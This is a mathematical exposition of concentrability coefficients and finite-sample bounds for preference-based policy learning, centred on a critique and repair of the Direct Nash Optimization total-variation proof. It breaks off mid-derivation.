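# Concentrability coefficients and finite-sample error bounds for regression-based policy learning from offline preference data

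## Learning a policy from compared responses

A language model can learn from comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a training algorithm then raises the probability of responses like the one picked. One family of algorithms does this by regression: it fits the logarithms of the model's probabilities to differences in quality between the two responses, using a fixed batch of response pairs. Because the batch is finite, the trained model differs from the one that unlimited data would have produced, and several theorems put an upper limit on the difference. The limit falls as the number of pairs grows and rises with the *concentrability coefficient*, which is higher when the sampled pairs give poorer coverage of the responses that the ideal model would give.

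### Policies, rewards and preferences

A prompt $x$ is drawn from a distribution $\rho$. A *policy* $\pi(y|x)$ is a probability distribution over responses $y$ for each prompt; here the policy is a language model. The theory treats a complete response as one action, although the model writes it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the number of possible actions therefore grows exponentially with the length of the response. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. The responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ come from data-collecting policies $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which are often the same. The label is either the winner (a hard label) or a probability that $y_1$ wins (a soft label).

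The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, explains such labels by a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ for each response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding the same bonus to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preferences.

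Some preferences do not fit any reward. Suppose three judges rank three responses, the first judge as a, b, c, the second as b, c, a and the third as c, a, b. A randomly chosen judge prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 2/3. A reward that fits these preferences would have to satisfy $r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a)$, which is impossible.

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, the paper whose central theorem comes next, therefore start from a general preference function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, which may assign any probability to any pair. As the reward of a response they take its win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$:

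$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t(\cdot|x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

The win rate against $\pi_t$ is again one number per response, but it changes with the policy. Suppose $\pi_t$ gives response a 80% of the time and b and c 10% each, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win. The win rates of a, b and c are then 0.50, 0.38 and 0.62. Response c looks best mostly because it tends to beat a, and 80% of the comparisons are against a. If $\pi_t$ had favored c, b would have looked best. DNO therefore works in rounds and recomputes the rewards in each one. It aims for a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy is an even mix of the three responses.

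### The target of one round

Maximizing reward outright would put all probability on one response, so each round also charges the policy for moving away from where it started. For a given prompt, the aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\eta > 0$ sets the charge. The problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the derivation out, and it takes three steps. First put both terms under one expectation:

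$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \eta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right] = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to 1. So divide by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_t(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$, and define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}.$$

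The objective now equals $-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \eta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so only $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. This $\pi^*$ is the *target policy*.

With $\eta = 0.1$ the three-response example gives a target of 69% for a, 3% for b and 28% for c. One round has nearly tripled the share of c and cut that of b by almost three quarters. A smaller $\eta$ would have moved the policy further. (The symbol is treacherous. Rafailov and colleagues call the same weight $\beta$, while Gao and colleagues write $\exp(\eta r)$, so that their $\eta$ is the reciprocal and a large value means bold steps where here it means cautious ones.)

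### Why fitting a policy becomes a regression

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, responses of only ten tokens already give about $10^{47}$ terms. The way round this is to solve the formula for the reward,

$$r(x,y) = \eta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} + \eta\log Z(x),$$

and then subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. For any policy $\pi$, the *log-ratio* of a response $y$ is $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_t(y|x))$. Subtracting the log-ratio of $y_2$ from that of $y_1$, multiplying by $\eta$ and merging the logarithms gives

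$$h_\pi(x,y_1,y_2) = \eta\log\left[\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y_2|x)}{\pi_t(y_1|x)}\right].$$

The target then satisfies $h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ for every pair. In the example, the probability of c rose from 0.10 to 0.279 and that of a fell from 0.80 to 0.694. The difference between their log-ratios, multiplied by 0.1, is 0.117, which equals the gap between their win rates.

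The converse holds too, and the method depends on it. Suppose some policy $\pi$ matches the reward difference on every pair. Then $\eta\log(\pi/\pi_t) - r$ takes the same value for all responses to a prompt, which makes $\pi$ proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{r/\eta}$, and since probabilities sum to 1, $\pi$ must be $\pi^*$. Working with differences loses nothing. A learner can treat $h_\pi$ as the prediction and the reward difference $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ as the quantity to predict, which is an ordinary regression whose adjustable part happens to be a language model. (Rosset and colleagues print $\eta Z_t(x)$ in their version of the reward formula where $\eta\log Z_t(x)$ belongs. The slip is harmless, because the term cancels either way.)

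Three losses for this regression recur in the literature. Below, $h$ stands for $h_\pi(x,y_1,y_2)$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the winner and loser of a hard-labeled pair.

| Loss | What the learner needs for a pair | Loss on that pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | One observed winner | $-\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(x,y^+,y^-)\big)$ |
| Squared loss (Gao and colleagues) | The reward difference $\Delta$ | $(h-\Delta)^2$ |
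| Soft-label cross-entropy (Rosset and colleagues) | The probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ | $-\sigma(\Delta)\log\sigma(h) - \sigma(-\Delta)\log\sigma(-h)$ |

The squared loss has slope $2(h-\Delta)$ in $h$ and the cross-entropy has slope $\sigma(h)-\sigma(\Delta)$, so both are minimized at $h = \Delta$. The DPO loss has slope $-\sigma(-h)$, which is never zero, so a single hard-labeled pair keeps widening the gap between winner and loser without limit. Disagreement among labels prevents this. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, averaging the DPO loss over the random winner gives exactly the soft-label cross-entropy, so the two have the same target and the hard labels only add noise. That noise slows learning, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove faster rates for learners that see reward differences instead of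 winners.

The losses give different results when preferences are cyclic. Response c beats a in two comparisons out of three, but the soft label built from their win rates is $\sigma(0.117)$, about 0.53. If all three pairs occur equally often, the average DPO loss is lowest at $h = 0$ everywhere, so training does not change the policy. Regression on win rates raises the probability of c from 10% to 28%. Exact win rates are unavailable in practice, so Rosset and colleagues estimate them from a few sampled responses. The version of DNO they run goes back to hard labels on pairs with a wide margin, so their theorem applies to a more idealized procedure than the one that produced their benchmark scores.

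### Where the pairs come from

In *offline* learning, the pairs exist before training begins and the learner collects no more. In *fully online* learning, the learner samples from its latest policy, updates at once and never reuses the data. *Batched on-policy* learning falls between the two. The learner freezes its policy, samples a batch the size of a whole dataset, trains on it for perhaps several passes, and repeats. It may also mix in responses from elsewhere, such as a stronger teacher model. These terms are used loosely. Rosset and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "batched on-policy" method is neither entirely online nor strictly on-policy, and Kim and colleagues attach a similar caution to the word "online". The label makes little difference to the mathematics of a single round, because the round is an offline regression once the batch is complete. The distinction matters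 between rounds, when a better policy can supply better pairs.

The policy that generates the pairs can differ from the policy in the denominator of the log-ratios, because the identity $h_{\pi^*} = \Delta$ holds for each pair regardless of how it was generated. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, therefore analyze the loss, the normalizing policy and the sampling policy as separate choices. By contrast, in standard reinforcement learning for language models, for instance with the PPO algorithm, the objective is an average over responses from the policy being trained, so the learner has to keep sampling from that policy.

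But a loss can only correct errors on pairs that appear in the data. Suppose that, in the example, the data contain a and b but never c. The regression then fixes the ratio of a's probability to b's at about 26 to 1, but does not constrain the probability of c. The target, which gives c 28%, fits these data perfectly, but so does a policy that gives c 90% and divides the rest between a and b in the same ratio. More pairs of a and b would not distinguish the two policies.

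Scarcity is the milder and more common case. If c appears in 1% of the pairs, the average squared error on those pairs can be up to a hundred times the average over all the data. A policy that often answers c will incur that larger error. Moving an error bound from the data distribution to the target distribution is called a *change of measure*, and the concentrability coefficient is the factor by which the bound can grow.

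### Distances between policies

How far apart are two policies? For distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses to one prompt, the *total variation distance* is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|.$$

The total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ lies between 0 and 1, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of responses. Because it covers every set of responses, it is hard to bound but useful to know. For example, if the distance between a learned policy and its target is 0.05, the rates at which the two refuse a request, or make a particular error, differ by at most five percentage points.

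KL, in the same notation, is $\sum_y p(y)\log(p(y)/q(y))$. The *chi-squared divergence* squares the differences and divides by $q$:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y \frac{(p(y)-q(y))^2}{q(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right] - 1.$$

Neither KL nor chi-squared is symmetric, and both are infinite when $p$ gives weight to a response that $q$ never produces. They differ sharply on responses that $q$ rarely produces. If $p$ gives a response probability 0.5 and $q$ gives it 0.001, that response adds about 3 to KL and about 250 to chi-squared. All three are *f-divergences*, meaning that each is the average under $q$ of a convex function of $p/q$ that equals zero where the ratio is 1. In the running example, the total variation distance between $\pi_t$ and $\pi^*$ is 0.18, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$ is 0.15 and $\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$ is 0.39.

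*Pinsker's inequality* connects the first two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)^2 \le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Since KL never exceeds chi-squared, a small value of either one forces a small total variation distance. The proof of the DNO theorem uses the inequality for two outcomes only. If $z$ is a true win probability and $\hat z$ a predicted one, then

$$z\log\frac{z}{\hat z} + (1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-\hat z} \;\ge\; 2(z-\hat z)^2.$$

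The left side is the amount by which the soft-label cross-entropy exceeds its minimum. A low loss therefore implies a small squared error in the predicted probabilities.

### Reading a finite-sample bound

A finite-sample bound holds for a stated number of pairs $N$, whereas asymptotic theory describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Under such a bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the data, the error is at most an expression in $N$, $\delta$ and the size of the policy class $\Pi$, the set of policies among which the regression chooses.

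The typical expression, $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, comes from a short counting argument. Suppose that $\Pi$ is finite and contains the target. A bad candidate, one with true average error $\varepsilon$, can still match $N$ random pairs as well as the target does if it is lucky, and for losses like the ones above the probability of such luck is roughly $e^{-N\varepsilon}$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ bad candidates, so the probability that any of them is lucky is at most $|\Pi|\,e^{-N\varepsilon}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

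$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.01% adds only about 6 to the numerator in this formula, but a large policy class can add far more. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 78 billion, far more than the number of pairs in any preference dataset. In principle, the formula can also handle infinite classes if $|\Pi|$ is replaced with a *covering number* (how many policies it takes to come close to every policy in the class). Still, for language models it is safer to read these bounds as descriptions of how error scales than as forecasts of its size. When the squared total variation distance falls like $1/N$, as in the DNO theorem, halving the distance takes four times as many pairs. If the coefficient doubles, the number of pairs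 must also double to keep the bound the same.

The counting argument bounds the error only on response pairs drawn from the data distribution. Bounding the error on the target policy's own responses requires the change of measure.

### How concentrability reached preference learning

The coefficient is older than language-model training and comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, a way of learning good behavior from past records, such as a hospital's treatment histories, without new trials. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) name two difficulties that set this field apart: the records reflect somebody else's decisions, and they rarely include every action in every situation.

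Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, gave the condition a simple form, crediting the original definition to Munos in 2003. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the frequency of action $a$ in state $s$ in the data, and let $\nu(s,a)$ be its frequency at some time step under some other policy. They assume a finite number $C$ with

$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C$$

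for every state, every action and every $\nu$ that any policy could produce. Under this assumption and a condition on the class $\mathcal{F}$ of value functions (estimates of future reward), a standard algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, as a fraction of the largest possible return, after a number of samples of order

$$\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

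Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The powers of $1-\gamma$ account for long chains of decisions and have no counterpart when a whole response is one action. The rest of the expression carries over almost unchanged to preference learning. Chen and Jiang also showed that some such assumption is necessary. If the environment can be arbitrary, a polynomial number of samples is not enough, even with the most favorable data distribution.

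Requiring the data to cover every policy is excessive, though. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives a two-option example in which the data contain plenty of the good option and hardly any of the bad one. Finding a good policy there should be easy, but $C$ is very large because some policy picks the bad option.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, loosened the requirement in two ways. First, they replaced the ratio of frequencies with a ratio of squared errors, which divides a value function's average squared error under the new distribution by its average under the data and takes the largest result over the class. This ratio never exceeds the largest ratio of frequencies, and it can be far smaller when the functions in the class make similar errors under both distributions. Second,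 they compared their learned policy only with policies that the data cover. This is possible because of *pessimism*, which means that the learner scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, so lucky guesses about unrecorded actions don't raise a policy's score.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended coverage of a single comparison policy to preference data. This vocabulary has since become standard for language models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under $\pi$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the pairs. This average equals one plus the chi-squared divergence defined above. For a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, it reduces to one over the probability of that response under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$,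 which is the form *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses. For example, if the reference model produces the best response once in a thousand tries, a policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of 1,000.

Rosset and colleagues adapted the ratio of squared errors from Xie and colleagues, replacing errors in value functions with errors in log-ratio differences. They also noted that whoever trains a language model can generate new responses, and so can choose $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ based on how they affect the coefficient. Offline reinforcement learning does not allow this choice because its data have already been collected, as with a hospital's records of last year's patients.

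## The total-variation bound and its proof

Rosset and colleagues prove their bound for Algorithm 1, an idealized version of DNO. It starts from the policy that gives every response the same probability and runs for $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner computes the win rate $r_t(x,y)$ of every response to every prompt against the current policy $\pi_t$. It draws $N$ prompts from $\rho$ and, for each prompt, one response from $\mu_1$ and one from $\mu_2$. It then sets $\pi_{t+1}$ to the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest average soft-label cross-entropy on those $N$ pairs. The final output is a mixture that answers each prompt using one of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$, chosen uniformly at random.

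The theorem assumes these win rates are known, so every training pair has the exact label $\sigma(\Delta)$, whereas the practical variant of DNO uses estimated win rates.

### The statement

The theorem covers a single round. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the regression returns and $\pi^*$ for the exact update of $\pi_t$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $N$ pairs,

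$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot|x),\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; c\,\frac{C\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is an absolute constant and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The left side averages squared distances over prompts, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical distance of 0.1, but the distance on a particular prompt can be much larger.

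$R_{\max}$ comes from the *boundedness* assumption, which requires $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_t(y|x))$ to lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ for every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, every prompt $x$ and every response $y$. With $R_{\max}=5$, every policy in the class must give each response a probability within a factor of about 148 of the probability under $\pi_t$. The second assumption, *realizability*, is that $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$.

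The concentrability coefficient $C$ needs some notation. Let $L$ be the error in the log-probability of one response, and $D$ the difference between two such errors:

$$L(y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}, \qquad D = L(y_1)-L(y_2).$$

Then $C$ is a number for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[D^2\big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\mu_1,\,y_2\sim\mu_2}\big[D^2\big],$$

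where both sides also average over prompts. In the main text of their paper, Rosset and colleagues define $C$ as the exact ratio of the two sides. That ratio depends on $\hat\pi$ and hence on the random data. For the formal version in the appendix they take a single $C$ that works for every policy the algorithm could return in this round and for every target it could have had. They describe these definitions as "intentionally simplified" and leave a full analysis to others.

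### From the loss to the predicted probabilities

For a given pair, let $z = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the true label and $\hat z = \sigma(h_{\hat\pi})$ the learned policy's prediction. The printed proof opens with a bound that it credits to standard results on regression with the logarithmic loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z\log\hat z + (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

(The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times".) This can't be the intended inequality. The left side is the average loss with its sign reversed, and since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the inequality holds for every policy, however bad. Restoring the sign makes the problem worse. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the labels lie between $\sigma(-1)\approx 0.27$ and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. On such labels even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of at least 0.58, so no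 amount of data brings the loss near zero.

What does go to zero is the *excess loss*, the amount by which the loss exceeds that of a perfect prediction:

$$z\log\frac{z}{\hat z} + (1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-\hat z}.$$

By realizability, $\pi^*$ belongs to $\Pi$ and predicts every label exactly, so its excess loss is zero on every pair. The learner picks the policy with the lowest average loss on the sample, so the average excess loss of $\hat\pi$ there is at most zero. Since excess loss is never negative, it must be zero on each sampled pair. With exact labels, $\hat\pi$ therefore reproduces all $N$ of them, and its error comes entirely from pairs not in the sample.

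The next printed step applies Pinsker's inequality, in a form four times weaker than the one given earlier, to turn excess loss into squared error in probability. A concentration lemma from Xie and colleagues then carries the result from the sample to the distribution that generated it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(z-\hat z)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The subscript $\mu$ stands for $x\sim\rho$, $y_1\sim\mu_1$ and $y_2\sim\mu_2$. The conclusion is correct once the excess loss replaces the loss.

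There is also a way to reach it that tolerates noise. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, the work that Rosset and colleagues cite at this point, bound the error on the whole distribution directly. They allow any label between 0 and 1, including a coin flip, as long as its average given the pair is the true probability and the class contains the function that gives these averages. For one label per example, their theorem reads

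$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(\hat z-z)^2}{\hat z+z}\right] \;\le\; \frac{4\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The denominator is at most 2, so the mean squared error is at most $8\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$.

The bound does not quite cover a learner that estimates its win rates. Suppose the learner compares each response with a single sampled opponent, records 0 or 1 as its win rate, and feeds the difference into the logistic function. The average label is then a linear function of the true win-rate difference, running from $\sigma(-1)$ to $\sigma(1)$, while the correct label follows the logistic curve. The two differ by at most 0.007, but this shifts the fitted reward difference by up to 0.03. The policy's log-ratios are reward differences divided by $\eta$, so at $\eta=0.1$ the relative probability of two responses can be off by a factor of 1.36. More pairs won't remove this bias, but averaging over several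 opponents per pair would shrink it. The squared loss doesn't have this problem. Gao and colleagues show that regressing on the difference between two comparisons with a sampled opponent has the exact win-rate difference as its best fit, because the comparisons don't pass through a nonlinear function.

### Undoing the logistic function

So far the bound concerns probabilities. The proof needs it for the reward differences inside them, so it has to undo $\sigma$. Put $a=\Delta$ and $b=h_{\hat\pi}$. Rosset and colleagues assert that

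$$|a-b| \;\le\; \frac{\eta R_{\max}}{1-\sigma(1)}\,\big|\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)\big|.$$

This step requires $b$ to be bounded because $\sigma$ flattens out for large inputs, where a large error in $b$ may barely change $\sigma(b)$. Without a bound on $b$, the ratio of the error in $b$ to the resulting error in $\sigma(b)$ could be arbitrarily large.

The inequality as printed is wrong in two ways. First, $b$ is $\eta$ times a difference of two log-ratios, so it ranges over $\pm 2\eta R_{\max}$, but the paper gives the range as $\pm\eta R_{\max}$. Second, the constant is too small when $\eta R_{\max}$ is small. At $\eta R_{\max}=1$ it equals 3.72, but the ratio of $|a-b|$ to $|\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)|$ is 5.09 for $a$ and $b$ both near 1, and 6.68 for $a=1$ and $b=2$. The ratio is never below 4, because the logistic function's slope is at most 1/4. The printed inequality therefore fails for every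 pair of distinct numbers unless $\eta R_{\max}$ is at least 1.08.

How much this matters depends on $\eta R_{\max}$. Here is the true worst case with the correct range for $b$:

| $\eta R_{\max}$ | Printed constant | True worst case | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | at least 4 | more than tenfold |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 5.09 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 3.72 | 6.68 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 11.2 | 18.8 | 1.7 times |
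| 10 | 37.2 | 70.6 | 1.9 times |

From 1 upwards the printed constant is too small by less than a factor of 2, which the unspecified $c$ can absorb. As $\eta R_{\max}$ approaches zero the shortfall grows without limit, and no absolute constant covers it. A version that always holds is

$$|a-b| \;\le\; 8\,\max(1,\,\eta R_{\max})\,\big|\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)\big|.$$

The two assumptions together rule out most of the dangerous case. If $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$ and all log-ratios stay within $R_{\max}$, then no two win rates for the same prompt can differ by more than $2\eta R_{\max}$. Since $\pi_t$ beats itself half the time, some response has a win rate of at least 0.5. Some of the strings a language model could produce are gibberish and lose almost every comparison. The win rates therefore span at least about 0.5, so $\eta R_{\max}$ must be at least about 0.25. In that range, the printed constant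 is too small by a factor of less than 5.

### From log-ratios to total variation

What remains is algebra, and it is the nicest part of the proof. The target satisfies $h_{\pi^*}=\Delta$ on every pair, so the error in the reward difference is

$$\Delta - h_{\hat\pi} = h_{\pi^*}-h_{\hat\pi} = \eta\,D.$$

The policy $\pi_t$ has dropped out, since it appears in both log-ratios. A bound on the squared error in rewards is now a bound on $\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[D^2]$, and dividing by $\eta^2$ leaves

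$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[D^2\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{R_{\max}^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

This still describes only pairs drawn from the data-collecting policies. By the definition of $C$, changing the measure so that $y_1$ comes from $\pi^*$ and $y_2$ from $\hat\pi$ increases the average of $D^2$ by a factor of at most $C$. The theorem does not bound $C$ itself. If the data leave out responses on which the two policies disagree, $C$ can be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

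Next, expand the square. The proof draws the two responses independently, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[L^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[L^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[L]\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[L].$$

The average of $L$ under $\pi^*$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$. Under $\hat\pi$ it is $-\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$, because the ratio inside the logarithm is the inverse of the one in that divergence. The last term therefore equals $+2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$. It cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a valid lower bound on $\mathbb{E}[D^2]$. This also explains why the definition of $C$ draws one response from each policy. If both came from $\pi^*$, the last term would be $-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)^2$ and could not be dropped.

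The two remaining terms bound the total variation distance. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so each term is at least the square of the average of $|L|$ under its own policy. Add the two averages, and the result is

$$\sum_y \big(\pi^*(y|x)+\hat\pi(y|x)\big)\left|\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\right|.$$

Rosset and colleagues recognize this as an f-divergence, with $f(u)=(1+u)|\log u|$. Total variation is the f-divergence with $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$, and the first function is never below the second, so the sum is at least the total variation distance. That suffices for their purpose but gives a lot away. The standard inequality $|\log u|\ge 2|u-1|/(u+1)$ shows that the sum is at least *four* times the distance. Since $a^2+b^2\ge (a+b)^2/2$, the outcome for each prompt is

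$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\big] \;\ge\; 8\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)^2.$$

Averaging over prompts and combining this with the change of measure completes the proof.

### Repairing the proof

The conclusion holds despite the errors. If the labels are exact, a shorter proof gives an explicit constant without inverting the logistic function.

Since $\hat\pi$ reproduces every label and $\sigma$ is one-to-one, $D$ is zero on all $N$ sampled pairs. By boundedness, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_t)$ and $\log(\hat\pi/\pi_t)$ both lie within $\pm R_{\max}$, so their difference $L$ lies within $\pm 2R_{\max}$. $D$ is a difference of two values of $L$, so it lies within $\pm 4R_{\max}$, and $D^2 \le 16R_{\max}^2$.

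Now take any policy in $\Pi$ and suppose that its average $D^2$ over the data distribution is $\varepsilon$. A quantity that never exceeds $16R_{\max}^2$ can only average $\varepsilon$ if it is nonzero with probability at least $\varepsilon/(16R_{\max}^2)$. The chance that it is zero on $N$ independent pairs is then at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{16R_{\max}^2}\right)^{N} \;\le\; e^{-N\varepsilon/(16R_{\max}^2)}.$$

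The counting argument for finite classes then gives $\mathbb{E}_\mu[D^2]\le 16R_{\max}^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. Multiply by $C$ for the change of measure and divide by 8 for the comparison with total variation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\,C\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

This is the theorem with $c=2$, and it holds for any $\eta$.

If the labels are noisy but correct on average, the shortcut no longer works because $\hat\pi$ doesn't fit the sample perfectly. The longer proof still works with the bound of Foster and Krishnamurthy and the corrected inequality for $\sigma$. It gives a constant of 64 and replaces $R_{\max}^2$ with the larger of $R_{\max}^2$ and $1/\eta^2$. The $1/\eta^2$ appears because log-ratios are reward differences divided by $\eta$, so errors caused by label noise are divided by $\eta$ too. With $\eta=0.1$ and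 $R_{\max}=5$, $1/\eta^2$ is 100 and $R_{\max}^2$ is 25, so this replacement makes the bound four times larger, in addition to the increase from the larger constant.

Noise also explains a warning that Rosset and colleagues attach to their practical algorithm. That algorithm trains on observed winners as if every label were 1, although an exact label never exceeds 0.73. Multiplying both the rewards and $\eta$ by some $c'>1$ pushes the labels toward 0 and 1 without changing the target policy. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) go through this argument in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, an independent re-implementation of DNO, and note that their learning-rate search does not test it. A test would vary the rescaled $\eta$ while holding fixed the required rating gap between winner and loser. Rescaling loosens the bound because, when the proof undoes $\sigma$, the factor $1/(1-\sigma(1))\approx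 3.7$ becomes $1/(1-\sigma(c'))$, which equals $1+e^{c'}$. For $c'=3$ that is about 21, and since the factor enters squared, the bound requires 32 times as many pairs, an increase that would not occur with exact labels.

### A worked sample size

Suppose the constant is 1, $C=10$, $R_{\max}=5$ and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=103$, and the aim is a typical distance of 0.1. Solving the bound for $N$ gives

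$$N = \frac{10\times 25\times 103}{0.1^2} = 2{,}575{,}000,$$

or about 2.6 million pairs. The constant of 2 from the shorter proof doubles that. With fewer than 25,750 pairs the bound exceeds 1, which a squared total variation distance never does, so it carries no information at all.

The value 103 is generous to the theorem. It corresponds to a failure probability of 5% and a class of $e^{100}$ policies, which is about the number of settings that nine 16-bit parameters can take. Changing one input at a time gives:

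| Change | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 million |
| Failure probability 0.01% instead of 5% | 2.7 million |
| Distance 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 10.3 million |
| $R_{\max}=10$ instead of 5 | 10.3 million |
| $C=100$ instead of 10 | 25.8 million |
| All settings of a 7-billion-parameter model, 16 bits each | 1.9 quadrillion |

The last row follows from counting policies. The theorem does not rule out $\hat\pi$ being close to $\pi^*$ with far fewer pairs.

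### From distance to win rate

A small distance to the target is only worth having if the target is an improvement. Rosset and colleagues show that it is. By construction, $\pi^*$ maximizes the probability of beating $\pi_t$ minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_t$. The policy $\pi_t$ itself scores exactly 1/2 on this objective, because it beats itself half the time at zero divergence. The maximum can't be lower, so

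$$P(\pi^*\succ\pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t),$$

with the divergence averaged over prompts. The objective also equals $\eta\log Z - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ for any $\pi$, as the derivation of the target showed. Comparing its values at $\pi^*$ and at $\pi_t$ turns the inequality into an identity:

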